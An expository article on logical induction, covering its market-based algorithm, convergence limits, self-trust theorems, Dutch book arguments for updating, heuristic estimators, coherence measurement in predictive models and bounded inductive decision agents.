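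Because there is no way to know which budget a trader needs, the firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The copy of trader 3 with a budget of 2 dollars, for example, trades at 1/32 of its normal size. Before this reduction, a copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the whole firm can lose at most the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b, which is 2 dollars.

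To keep the calculation finite, the firm admits trader k on day k, so only n traders take part on day n. Each trader still has infinitely many budgets, but all sufficiently large ones leave its orders unchanged, so the firm adds these identical copies together as a single order.

The algorithm can now repeat two steps each day. The trading firm produces its combined strategy from past prices, and the market maker finds new prices at which that strategy gains at most 1/2ⁿ. To see that the resulting market is a logical inductor, suppose an efficient trader could exploit it:

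1. The trader appears in the list at some position k. Missing the first k − 1 days changes its net worth by only a limited amount, so it still exploits the market.
2. With a large enough budget b, the budgeter never changes its orders, so this copy also exploits the market.
3. The firm's net worth is at least 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ of this copy's net worth, minus the 2 dollars that the others might lose. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so the firm's possible gains have no limit.
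4. The market maker keeps the firm's total gain below 1 dollar, which is a contradiction.

The same argument limits each trader's gains. The firm gains less than 1 dollar and the other copies together lose at most 2 dollars, so trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of 5 dollars, the limit is 98,304 dollars.

### Running time

The search for prices becomes impractical almost immediately. If the firm trades ten sentences and the market maker tries every price in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ possible lists of prices. The market maker may have to check each list against 1,024 combinations of truth values. By the tenth day, it must also keep the firm's gain below a tenth of a cent, and prices in whole cents may be too coarse for that. The budgeter adds to the work because its rule for shrinking an order compares all the open worlds, and their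 number can double with each new sentence.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the running time. They chose their definitions to make the proofs clear, and the time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers.

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, a small package that favours simplicity over speed, makes the algorithm usable by leaving out the full list of traders. The user supplies a trading strategy with each new observation, and the program finds prices that resist exploitation by the strategies supplied so far. In its sample run, the first update prices "the sky is blue" at 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at 0. These prices are badly incoherent, but the program has to correct them only if someone supplies a trader who would profit from them. The package shows that the steps work on small examples, but it doesn't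 test how quickly the full algorithm would learn.

### How long convergence takes

A logical inductor that spends more time on each day's prices could need fewer days to approach its final prices. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how large this trade-off is. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* relates the two by proving that if we keep only certain widely spaced days of an ordinary logical inductor, and the theorems released by those days, the remaining prices satisfy the criterion even against traders with exponential computing time.

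Keeping only some of the original market's days can produce a market that stronger traders can't exploit, because a trader's time limit depends on the number of the day. If the nth day we keep comes late enough in the original sequence, a polynomial in that day's original number allows more time than an exponential in n. A trader that exploits the selected days could therefore exploit the original market by trading only on those days. Its holdings don't change in between, and the deductive process can only rule out worlds, so waiting can't increase its possible losses.

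No logical inductor for arithmetic can come with a computable deadline for learning theorems. Suppose a program could take any statement φ and any margin ε and give a day after which the price of φ, if φ is provable, always stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any φ is provable by running two searches at once:

- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a margin and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price of φ is at or below 1 − ε.

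If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not provable, a logical inductor's price for it converges to a value below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches together would therefore decide whether any arithmetical statement is provable, which no algorithm can do. So the deadline program can't exist, however much time the market spends on each day.

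### Whether listing every strategy is a form of insight

One critic compares the algorithm to an author who writes by generating every possible string of characters in arbitrary order. The algorithm never identifies which strategies are promising, and succeeds only because it eventually tries them all. Similarly, trying every rational number one after another would eventually get arbitrarily close to a zero of a function. Newton's method also does this under suitable conditions, but it uses the function's slope to choose the next guess.

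The critic's more technical complaint is that the guarantees hold for each trader separately. On any given day, the firm includes only finitely many traders, so we can't infer from the criterion alone which patterns the prices already reflect. If the firm stopped adding traders after some enormous number, no difference in the prices would appear within anyone's lifetime, but the market would no longer be guaranteed to satisfy the criterion.

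Kosoy replied that asymptotic results are normal in theoretical computer science, and that the algorithm is an existence proof and was not meant to be practical. A firm that stopped hiring would still protect the market from the traders it had already hired. Kosoy also expects efficient analogues to exist for large, natural classes of problem. For example, fitting a neural network to data is NP-hard in the worst case, but gradient descent, a simple method, often works well in practice for reasons theorists don't fully understand.

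The order of the traders matters a great deal because the paper's weights halve at every position. In a list sorted by length, a 20-bit program comes after about a million shorter ones. A trader at position one million with a budget of 5 dollars could grow its money by 5% a day for about 14 million days before reaching its limit. Kosoy suggested weighting traders by program length instead, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The factor for a 20-bit program is then about one in a million, and the same trader would reach its limit in about 345 days.

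Better weights therefore answer part of the objection, because they give simple strategies a useful limit, measured in days. The critic agreed that results for a well-chosen order would be interesting. But the firm would still have to run all the short programs, and the market maker would still have to search for prices. Kosoy's comparison with neural networks is a reason to look for a faster method, but it doesn't include one.

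### Every logical inductor as a market

The algorithm gets its prices from a simulated market. Another logical inductor might calculate its prices differently, but Wentworth argued that they would still be the prices of some market that contains every efficient trader.

To construct this market, we take the prices as given and work out what the budgeted efficient traders would order at them. We then add a trader who always takes the opposite side, so supply equals demand at those prices. This would work for any prices, including exploitable ones, so we also require the extra trader to have a finite budget. Its possible losses are the other traders' possible gains, so if one of them could exploit the prices, the extra trader would eventually go bankrupt.

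Infinitely many traders can have an infinite combined gain even if each one's gains are limited. If trader k could gain 4ᵏ dollars and we scaled its orders by 1/2ᵏ, the total possible gain would still be infinite. We can keep the total finite by making each trader's weight small enough to offset its largest possible gain, but there may be no way to compute such weights.

Wentworth compares this with the theorems showing that an agent with consistent preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility. Just as such an agent needn't calculate utilities, a logical inductor needn't simulate any traders. The result also doesn't make prices easier to find, because working out the extra trader's orders requires already knowing the prices.

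### Replacing the search with an oracle

Bounded oracle induction removes the search for prices by assuming access to a bounded reflective oracle. This idealised device reports whether a program with a limited running time outputs 1 with a probability above p. The programs can call the oracle, so a program could query it about itself and do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's.

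The market is now a program that outputs a random string of bits, each representing the truth value of one sentence. The probability that a sentence comes out true is its price. To produce a string, the program usually does the following:

1. It picks a trader and a budget at random, favouring small budgets.
2. It asks the trader for a condition that the trader expects the true string to meet.
3. It draws a string from the market's own distribution, restricted to strings that meet this condition. If the trader might be over budget, it ignores the condition.

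The oracle lets the third step refer to the distribution that the program is still defining. Occasionally the program picks a string uniformly at random instead, so that no string has probability zero. If we ignore these cases, the price of A is 0.7 when traders with 70% of the weight always name A and the rest name "not A".

Naming a condition has the same effect as spending a dollar on shares. In this game, each trader spreads a dollar over the possible strings. If the true string is x, the trader receives the amount it placed on x divided by the market's probability for x. A trader who names A when its price is 0.25 places four times the market's probability on every string where A is true. It therefore receives 4 dollars if A is true and nothing otherwise, as if it had bought four shares at 25 cents.

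Because the prices come from a single distribution over strings, they obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day, not only in the limit. But the oracle can solve problems that are very hard for an ordinary computer. For example, it can solve the NP-complete satisfiability problem, which asks whether some string meets a given condition, by checking whether a random string has a positive probability of meeting it.

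Traders in bounded oracle induction can stake at most a dollar a day. Garrabrant and colleagues usually prove a property of logical inductors by describing a trader that would exploit any market without it. Most of these traders already meet the limit or come close, but a few make larger trades. The claim that these few can be adapted to the limit is only a conjecture, so bounded oracle induction may not have every property of a logical inductor.

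## Consistency between present and future beliefs

A predictor's prices today can be consistent with each other but conflict with the prices it will quote tomorrow. A trader who knows the predictor's rule for changing its prices can exploit that conflict. Paul Teller published this argument in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis, whose own version appeared in 1999. The argument supports conditioning, the rule that a predictor that learns B and nothing else should change its price for A to P(A | B), the old price of "A and B" divided by the old price of B.

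### A Dutch book across two days

Suppose a predictor prices "the barometer falls tonight" at 0.5 and "the barometer falls tonight and it rains tomorrow" at 0.4, so its conditional price for rain given a fall is 0.8. But its rule is to price rain at only 0.6 once the barometer has fallen. Today, a trader sells the predictor one "falls and rains" share and buys 0.6 of a "falls" share. If the barometer falls, the trader spends the winnings on a "rain" share at the new price.

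| | Falls, then rain | Falls, then dry | Doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader receives for the "falls and rains" share | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trader pays for 0.6 of a "falls" share | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Trader collects on the "falls" share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Trader pays for a "rain" share the next day | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Trader collects on the "rain" share | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Trader pays out on the "falls and rains" share | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
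| Trader keeps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The profit is the price of B times the gap between the conditional price and the new price, here 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1. If the new price is above the conditional price, the trader reverses every trade. Only a new price of P(A | B) prevents a sure win for the trader. Conversely, a coherent predictor that always updates by conditioning cannot be made to lose for certain, because every trade on either day has an expected gain of zero under today's probabilities.

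The trader needs to know in advance the predictor's rule for changing its prices, but doesn't need to know whether the barometer will fall. If nobody could foresee how the prices would change, the trader couldn't plan its bets. The argument therefore applies to rules for changing beliefs, not to individual changes.

### Learning by thinking

According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, conditioning is appropriate when experience makes a reasoner certain of some proposition and leaves the reasoner's conditional beliefs unchanged (rigidity). The philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied that all learning fits this description. Someone who glimpses the barometer through a dirty window might become 90% confident that it has fallen without becoming certain of anything. If the chance of rain is 0.8 after a fall and 0.2 otherwise, the new price for rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.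 This calculation, called Jeffrey conditioning, does not require certainty but still assumes rigidity.

Thinking can also violate rigidity. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. A coherent reasoner would already assign Zhang's theorem probability 1 and so learn nothing from it, as in the problem of old evidence. A bounded reasoner can assign it a lower probability, but to condition on it, the reasoner also needs a sensible probability for "Zhang's theorem and the twin prime conjecture are both true", which requires already knowing how the two are related. Working out that relationship changes the conditional probability itself.

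A bounded predictor's early prices may not give valid conditional probabilities. In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a market on day 17 prices ψ at 0.01 and "φ and ψ" at 0.12. Dividing the second price by the first gives a probability of 1,200% for φ given ψ.

The Dutch book argument also sets too strict a standard for a predictor that learns by calculating. If a program will finish calculating a digit of π tomorrow, anyone with a faster computer can work out tomorrow's price and trade on it today for a guaranteed profit. The program could avoid this loss only by never learning anything. Philosophers usually assume that the trader knows the predictor's present prices but not its future ones. Demski objects that this assumption makes little sense when the future prices can already be computed. Logical induction limits the trader's computing time instead.

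### The martingale condition and reflection

The martingale condition requires today's probability to equal today's expectation of tomorrow's probability. It restricts the average change but not the size of any one change or the reason for it. A probability of 0.6 can move to 0.8 or 0.4 with equal chance, because of new evidence or further thought. Conditioning always satisfies this requirement, because the average of P(A | B) and P(A | not B), weighted by the probabilities of B and not B, is P(A).

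A predictor that violates the condition is open to a Dutch book if it will also trade bets on its own future prices. Suppose it prices rain on Saturday at 0.7 but assigns equal probability to Friday prices of 0.8 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. A trader sells it a "rain" share for 70 cents and pays it 60 cents for a contract that pays out whatever Friday's price turns out to be. On Friday, the contract's payout is exactly enough to buy back the share, so the trader keeps 10 cents.

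In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, the reflection principle, which says that the probability of A, given that one's future probability for A will be r, should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale condition, but the martingale condition does not imply reflection. Suppose a predictor prices rain at 0.5 and expects to move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. This satisfies the martingale condition because the two future prices average 0.5. But if the predictor also thinks today that rain would follow 70% of the moves to 0.8 and 30% of the moves to 0.2, it violates reflection, because it expects its future self to overreact.

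Suppose a predictor gives probability 0.5 to its price for rain rising to 0.8, and today prices the statement "it rains and the future price of rain is 0.8" at 0.35. If the predictor will know its own price when the time comes, the expected future price of this statement is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The martingale condition requires today's price to equal the expected future price, so the predictor violates it for this statement, even if its prices for rain alone satisfy it. A trader can make a sure profit of 5 cents per $1 contract by combining a bet on this statement with a bet on whether the price of rain will rise to 0.8.

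Reflection is a poor rule for some future beliefs. Someone who expects to be drunk at midnight and sure then that they can drive home safely should not be sure of it now. A trader could profit from the difference, but the midnight belief is the mistaken one. Demski, who has developed Jeffrey's view for reasoners with limited computation, thinks a rational person trusts what a sound way of thinking will conclude, rather than whatever they happen to believe next. He acknowledges that this is an interpretation and doesn't follow from the axioms.

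On this view, the form of a single change in beliefs matters little. We can turn almost any probability distribution into any other by multiplying each world's probability by its own factor and rescaling the total to 1. The only exception is that a world with probability zero stays at zero. Computer scientists call these factors virtual evidence. Because they can represent nearly every change in beliefs, a useful standard has to restrict the pattern of changes over time.

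If a price swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader can keep buying low and selling high. The swings might stop while the trader is holding a share that turns out to be worthless, so the profit is never certain. This trading therefore doesn't count as exploitation under the classical standard, but it does under the logical induction criterion.

### What a logical inductor expects of itself

A logical inductor does not update its prices by conditioning, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove from the logical induction criterion that it satisfies approximate versions of these conditions. All the results except the theorem on conditioning assume axioms strong enough to describe computer programs, so that statements can refer to the market's own prices.

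The theorems concern sequences of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write out in polynomial time. They compare day n's prices with prices on the same day or on a later day f(n), such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. In the table, Pₙ is a price on day n, Eₙ is an expected value calculated from that day's prices, and ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows.

| Theorem | Guarantee | Tolerance |
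|---|---|---|
| Closure under conditioning | The conditional prices Pₙ(φ given ψ) form a logical inductor for the axioms plus ψ | None beyond the finite errors that the criterion always allows |
| Introspection | The market prices "Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ" near 1 if this is true and near 0 if it is false | Pₙ(φₙ) must be more than δₙ from aₙ and bₙ, where δₙ shrinks to zero; the error also shrinks to zero |
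| Paradox resistance | If χₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) is below p, then Pₙ(χₙ) ≈ p | An error that shrinks to zero |
| Expectations of probabilities | Eₙ(Pₙ(φₙ)) ≈ Pₙ(φₙ) | An error that shrinks to zero |
| No expected net update | Eₙ(price of φₙ on day f(n)) ≈ Pₙ(φₙ) | An error that shrinks to zero |
| Self-trust | If the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be above pₙ, φₙ is at least about pₙ likely | The condition takes effect gradually between pₙ and pₙ + δₙ, with an error that shrinks to zero |

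None of these theorems says how quickly the errors shrink.

For the first theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio of prices at 1, which rules out values like the 1,200% in the earlier example. By this theorem, we can condition a market based only on pure logic on the axioms of arithmetic and obtain a logical inductor for arithmetic. Its prices may differ from those the original market would have reached if the deductive process had released those axioms, since two logical inductors for the same theory can disagree about undecidable statements.

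Introspection and paradox resistance are compatible because introspection has limited precision. Let χₙ be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. As n grows, its price approaches 0.8, and so does the price of the equivalent statement "the price of χₙ is below 0.8". The market can assign a price near 1 to the statement that χₙ's price is between 0.79 and 0.81 without settling which side of 0.8 it is on. If the market priced every true statement about its own prices at 1 and every false one at 0, it would have to price χₙ at 0 or 1. But a price of 0 would make χₙ true, and a price of 1 would make it false.

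A trader can bet on an expected value by trading a bundle of shares, because the expected value is an average of share prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1 as the average price that day of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If a future price is equally likely on day 10 to be 0.8 or 0.4, the first four statements have a price of 1, the next four 0.5 and the last two 0, so the expected value is 0.6.

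This lets a trader use the Friday scheme inside the market. Whenever φₙ costs at least 10 cents more than the bundle for its price on day f(n), the trader sells φₙ, buys the bundle, and buys φₙ back on day f(n). Once the deductive process has established that day's price, the trader is at least 10 cents ahead in every remaining world and can start again. The trader limits its risk by keeping only one set of bets open at a time. If gaps of this size kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market, so the gaps must eventually stop. The theorem requires f(n) to be computable in time polynomial in f(n), so that the trader can recognise when to close each bet.

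Self-trust is close to reflection. Let I be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and rise linearly in between. Let T be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then, writing Eₙ for the market's expectation on day n, Eₙ(T × I) is at least pₙ × Eₙ(I), up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, if the market assigns probability 0.25 to a statement's price being clearly above 0.9 after more computation, it should assign about 0.225 or more to this happening and the statement being true.

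A sharp cutoff would fail for self-referential statements. Suppose χ is true exactly when its price on some future day is below 0.5. If that price is 0.5001, χ is false, but exact reflection would give it a probability of 0.5001. With the gradual condition and δₙ = 0.01, a price of 0.5001 gets a hundredth of the weight of a price above 0.51, so the violation is small.

A logical inductor trusts its future prices as defined by mathematics, but not necessarily the number its computer displays tomorrow, which a hardware fault could corrupt. It also need not trust a second logical inductor, even one that has run for far longer. Demski says the two would come to trust each other on questions with enough feedback, but he relies on an unpublished theorem, and he sees no reason for such trust on undecidable statements.

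### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

Logical inductors find their own evidence and satisfy these conditions only eventually. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) looks for an algorithm that would satisfy similar conditions for every set of arguments it is given. This still hypothetical algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). It works like a proof checker that also accepts arguments short of proof, and its estimate is only as good as the arguments it is given.

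Their main example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise this to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits should bring it to the true value, 78. Before seeing any of the proofs, the estimator should still expect its later estimate to be 90. Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation:

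G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), whenever Π′ is part of Π.

They also propose error orthogonality, by which an estimate of one quantity should not help to predict the error in another:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π.

If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

An algorithm could pass the first test, however poor its reasoning, by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning its current estimate. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider average errors over a known distribution of problems. An estimator is X-accurate if its error, multiplied by X, averages zero. Suppose we add up twenty random digits and always estimate 90. The average error is zero, but the estimate isn't accurate with respect to the first digit. The sum tends to be higher when that digit is high, so the error times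 the digit averages 8.25. Once we know the digit, we can correct the estimate by adding the digit and subtracting 4.5.

Even this standard can be computationally hard to meet. Christiano and colleagues proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for products of jointly normal random variables is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. They conjecture that no accurate estimator of any kind is practical to compute for these products. Approximately accurate estimates can be computed efficiently under some assumptions about X, but the general case remains open.

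### Measuring incoherence over time in working models

Many machine-learning systems have to anticipate their own updates. In active learning, for example, a model chooses which data to collect by predicting how much each option would improve it. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar et al., 2026) tests whether such models satisfy the martingale condition. It compares a model's current prediction, P, with Q, the average of its predictions after updating on data that is likely under the model. The model is coherent for that target and update if P and Q are equal.

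The distance between P and Q determines how much a trader can take. Let D be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. In the Saturday example, D = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Reason and colleagues assume that the predictor must always have enough money to cover the largest possible payment on each contract it has sold, without counting the contracts it holds. If it starts with 1 dollar and the trader scales the scheme by a factor α, it has 1 − 0.1α dollars left and may owe up to α, so the largest permitted α is 1/1.1. The sure loss is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9 cents. In general, the largest sure loss is a fraction D/(1 + D) of the predictor's wealth.

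No other book guarantees a larger loss. Let L be the sure loss and R the difference between the best and worst payoffs of the contracts on the target bought or sold before the update. All trades take place at the predictor's own prices, so it can lose for certain only by valuing these contracts differently under P and Q. The two values differ by at most D × R. The requirement to cover payments keeps R at or below 1 − L. Therefore L ≤ D(1 − L), so L ≤ D/(1 + D).

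Total variation is hard to estimate from a limited number of updates, so Reason and colleagues use the incoherence ratio instead. They sample data from the model's own predictions, update the model on them, record how its prediction moves, and repeat. The ratio is the square of the average move divided by the average squared deviation of the moves from that average. In the Saturday example, the price moves by +0.1 or −0.3, so the average move is −0.1 and each move deviates from it by 0.2. The ratio is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. Calculating the ratio requires no real test data, but its size depends on the problem, so it can only rank models on the same task.

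Exact coherence can also be tested by betting. A bettor starts with 1 dollar and bets that the next move will continue in the average direction of earlier ones. If the model is coherent, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The test is cautious about rejecting coherence. One approximate model had a ratio more than twice its standard error in all 30 trials, but the test rejected coherence within 500 updates in only four of them.

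Incoherence affects a decision only if it changes which option looks best. Reason and colleagues call a model action coherent if replacing P with Q in its objective leaves its choice unchanged. They study two ways of scoring the data a model might collect:

- The entropy form is the uncertainty in P minus the expected uncertainty after the update.
- The mutual-information form is the uncertainty in Q minus the same expected uncertainty.

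The entropy and mutual-information forms of the score are identical for a coherent model. For an incoherent one, Q can differ between options, so the two forms may rank them differently. In a small regression problem, exact Bayesian updating ranked point A as the best place to collect data. An approximation that ignored correlations between the model's parameters ranked point B first under the entropy form but A first under the mutual-information form.

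Four sets of experiments examined how much this matters. In the first, Gaussian processes, models that put probabilities on whole curves, summarised their data with 10 to 24 points. Using more points made the predictions more coherent and more accurate. But with 10 points, choosing a new set at each update raised the incoherence ratio from 0.124 to 1.16 without making the updated predictions less accurate.

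The second experiment compared models on eight tabular datasets. Exact Bayesian methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to predict from tables, made the most accurate predictions on seven of the eight datasets. But on all five classification datasets, its ratio was at least ten times that of a standard Bayesian approximation, which was usually less accurate.

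In the third, the approximation that ignores correlations started with 25 data points and chose 100 more. Reason and colleagues measured how much larger the prediction error was than with data chosen by exact Bayesian updating. They used log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the outcome. The entropy form added 0.270, more than the 0.156 added by choosing at random, while the mutual-information form added 0.008. Keeping the entropy form but making the predictions coherent over a random 5% of the available data removed 80% of its extra error. When the data contained much less noise, the approximation's uncertainty estimates were badly wrong, and the mutual-information form did no better than random choice.

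In the fourth experiment, eight approximate models each chose among ten batches of data in each of 1,000 simulated problems. The two forms led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Models with higher incoherence ratios generally had more distorted scores (average rank correlation 0.73). But two models with almost the same ratio, about 0.01, differed greatly in how much their error increased when the forms led to different choices. Choosing by the entropy form added an average of 0.030 to the error of one model and 0.0035 to that of the other, which was more accurate to begin with.

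Reason and colleagues conclude that the loss from incoherence depends mainly on a model's accuracy. Across the eight models, the average loss per disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's inaccuracy and 0.24 with its incoherence ratio. Eight models are a small sample, and across individual disagreements the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.01, respectively. Accuracy is therefore a good predictor of which of these models lose most from incoherence, but only weakly predicts which decisions will lead to large losses. In 37% to 49% of disagreements, depending on the model, the entropy form led to the better choice.

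## Extending inexploitability from predictions to choices

The family planning a picnic can combine a price for rain with its own utilities because eating outside doesn't change the weather. But many choices change what happens. Someone choosing between two jobs needs an estimate of how each would turn out, but will only see how one turns out. A predictor can be inexploitable and still give a bad estimate for the job the person turns down.

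### Bets on actions not taken

Suppose an agent can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill each day. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected payoff of each action, given that the agent takes it, and takes the bill with the higher estimate. Traders can bet on these estimates with conditional shares, which refund the price if the agent takes the other bill.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and uses it to hold the estimate for the five at 5 dollars and the estimate for the ten at zero. The agent takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because its bets on the five were accurate and the market refunds its bets on the ten, so it can do the same every day. A rival who knows what the ten is worth can bet against the low estimate, but gets a refund every time. No trader exploits the market, and the agent takes the five forever. Scott Garrabrant pointed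 out this problem in 2017.

The market's guarantees don't help because the estimate is a ratio of two prices that both shrink to zero. If the price of "the agent takes the ten" is 0.001, the price of "the agent takes the ten and receives 10 dollars" should also be about 0.001. If its price is 0.00001 instead, the error is less than a tenth of a cent, but the implied chance of receiving the 10 dollars falls from 100% to 1%.

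*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) had already described the extreme case in which an agent knows that it won't take an action. The action then has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Garrabrant and colleagues saw intuitive reasons to expect a logical inductor to have sensible beliefs about such actions, but left the question open. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposed that traders make a separate prediction for each possible action. This avoids dividing by zero, but gives no obvious guarantee about predictions for actions the agent never takes.

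### Exploring at random

An agent can force the bets to settle by taking each action at random with some small probability ε. The trader who holds the estimate for the ten at zero then loses money whenever the agent explores, so the agent learns to take the ten on all but a small fraction of days. But if one action is disastrous, an agent that makes millions of choices this way will eventually take it.

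Random exploration can also mislead an agent about the consequences of its choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everybody explores. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but someone known to steal routinely would never get the job. Exploration shows the agent only the consequences of stealing unpredictably.

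The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of 100 dollars times the market's probability that it will take the five. An agent that habitually takes the five gets about 105 dollars a day, and one that habitually takes the ten gets about 10. Because the market can't predict when the agent will explore, the bonus on a given day is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The ten therefore always looks 5 dollars better, so the agent learns to take it and loses almost the whole bonus.

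### Promises and tests

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent that estimates the reward only of the option it chooses, not of every action. The agent must test any strategy whose predicted reward repeatedly exceeds that estimate.

On each day t, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate eₜ of that reward. The theory doesn't define what the other options would have paid, and the agent aims only for a high reward today, whatever this does to later days. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option each day and promises a reward hₜ. We fix a class of hypotheses in advance, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent for that class if it meets two requirements:

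1. No overestimation: the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T days eventually stays below every positive number.
2. Coverage: the agent rejects a hypothesis on any day when hₜ is greater than eₜ. If it rejects a hypothesis on infinitely many days, it must have a set of test days on which it followed the recommendation. The hypothesis's record is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the tests so far, and on the days of rejection this record must fall towards minus infinity.

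We can think of a hypothesis as a bidder who offers to pay hₜ for the right to choose the option and keep the reward. An agent may keep refusing bids above its own estimate only if the bidder's losses on past purchases grow without limit.

This solves the problem of the two bills. Suppose the five pays 0.5 and the ten pays 1. An agent that always takes the five and estimates 0.5 doesn't overestimate, but the hypothesis "take the ten, which pays 1" promises more every day. However often the agent tests this hypothesis, its record stays at zero, because the ten pays exactly what was promised. The agent can therefore reject it on only finitely many days, after which the agent's own estimate must be 1. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then take the ten nearly every day.

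A simpler rule is to repeat whichever strategy has earned the most, which psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show how biased testing can make this rule fail. Suppose the agent may take one of several sums each day. One strategy takes the largest sum, and another takes the smallest sum above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first on days with offers of 0.3 and 0.4, and the second on days with offers of 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse strategy looks better because it was tested on days with higher offers. Promises correct for this, because an agent that follows a hypothesis promising the largest sum each day always receives that sum.

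### Choosing by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using a daily auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some money, recommends an option and predicts the reward for choosing it. It bids the predicted reward, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Like the budgeted traders in a logical inductor, a hypothesis that keeps overestimating the reward runs out of money.

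Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that none stays bankrupt forever. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) on every day n after day i. The allowances have to satisfy two conditions, one for each requirement:

- The total paid out per day must shrink to zero on average. No bidder can go into debt, so the winners' combined losses, which are the agent's total overestimation, can't exceed the allowances paid so far. In this version, that is less than 24 over the first million days.
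- Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited amount in the long run. If it promises more than the winning bid but still loses the auction, it must have less money than it promised. It has therefore lost nearly all its allowances on earlier tests, and these losses grow without limit.

The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes time of order g(t) on day t, the auction takes time of order g(t) × q(t), where q must grow without bound but can grow very slowly. Some extra time is unavoidable if the class contains every program that runs in time of order g(t). If the agent also ran in that time, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because it would never choose the recommended option.

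### What the agent is sure to earn

If in each decision the agent can easily identify an option guaranteed to pay at least some known amount, its average reward will in the limit be at least the average of those amounts. A hypothesis that recommends this option and estimates its reward at the known amount never overestimates, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. This protects the agent from schemes that would repeatedly take money it could have kept.

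The result holds even if the environment predicts the agent's choice. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that chooses deterministically would know its choice in advance and so know that the other option was better, which contradicts its choosing the best option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A nearly every day, because B gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

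Oesterheld and colleagues use remote digits of π as an example of options that only look random. On day t, the agent chooses between a known sum x and a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit. Consider a hypothesis that always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If no method within the agent's computing limits predicts these digits better than chance, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test and the agent must stop rejecting it. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. The agent therefore learns to take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the known sum when x is above it.

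When two such agents play a game against each other, the criterion constrains their play much less. Each must earn at least what it could guarantee with a single fixed action. Agents satisfying the criterion can converge arbitrarily close to any pattern of joint play that gives each of them more than this amount.

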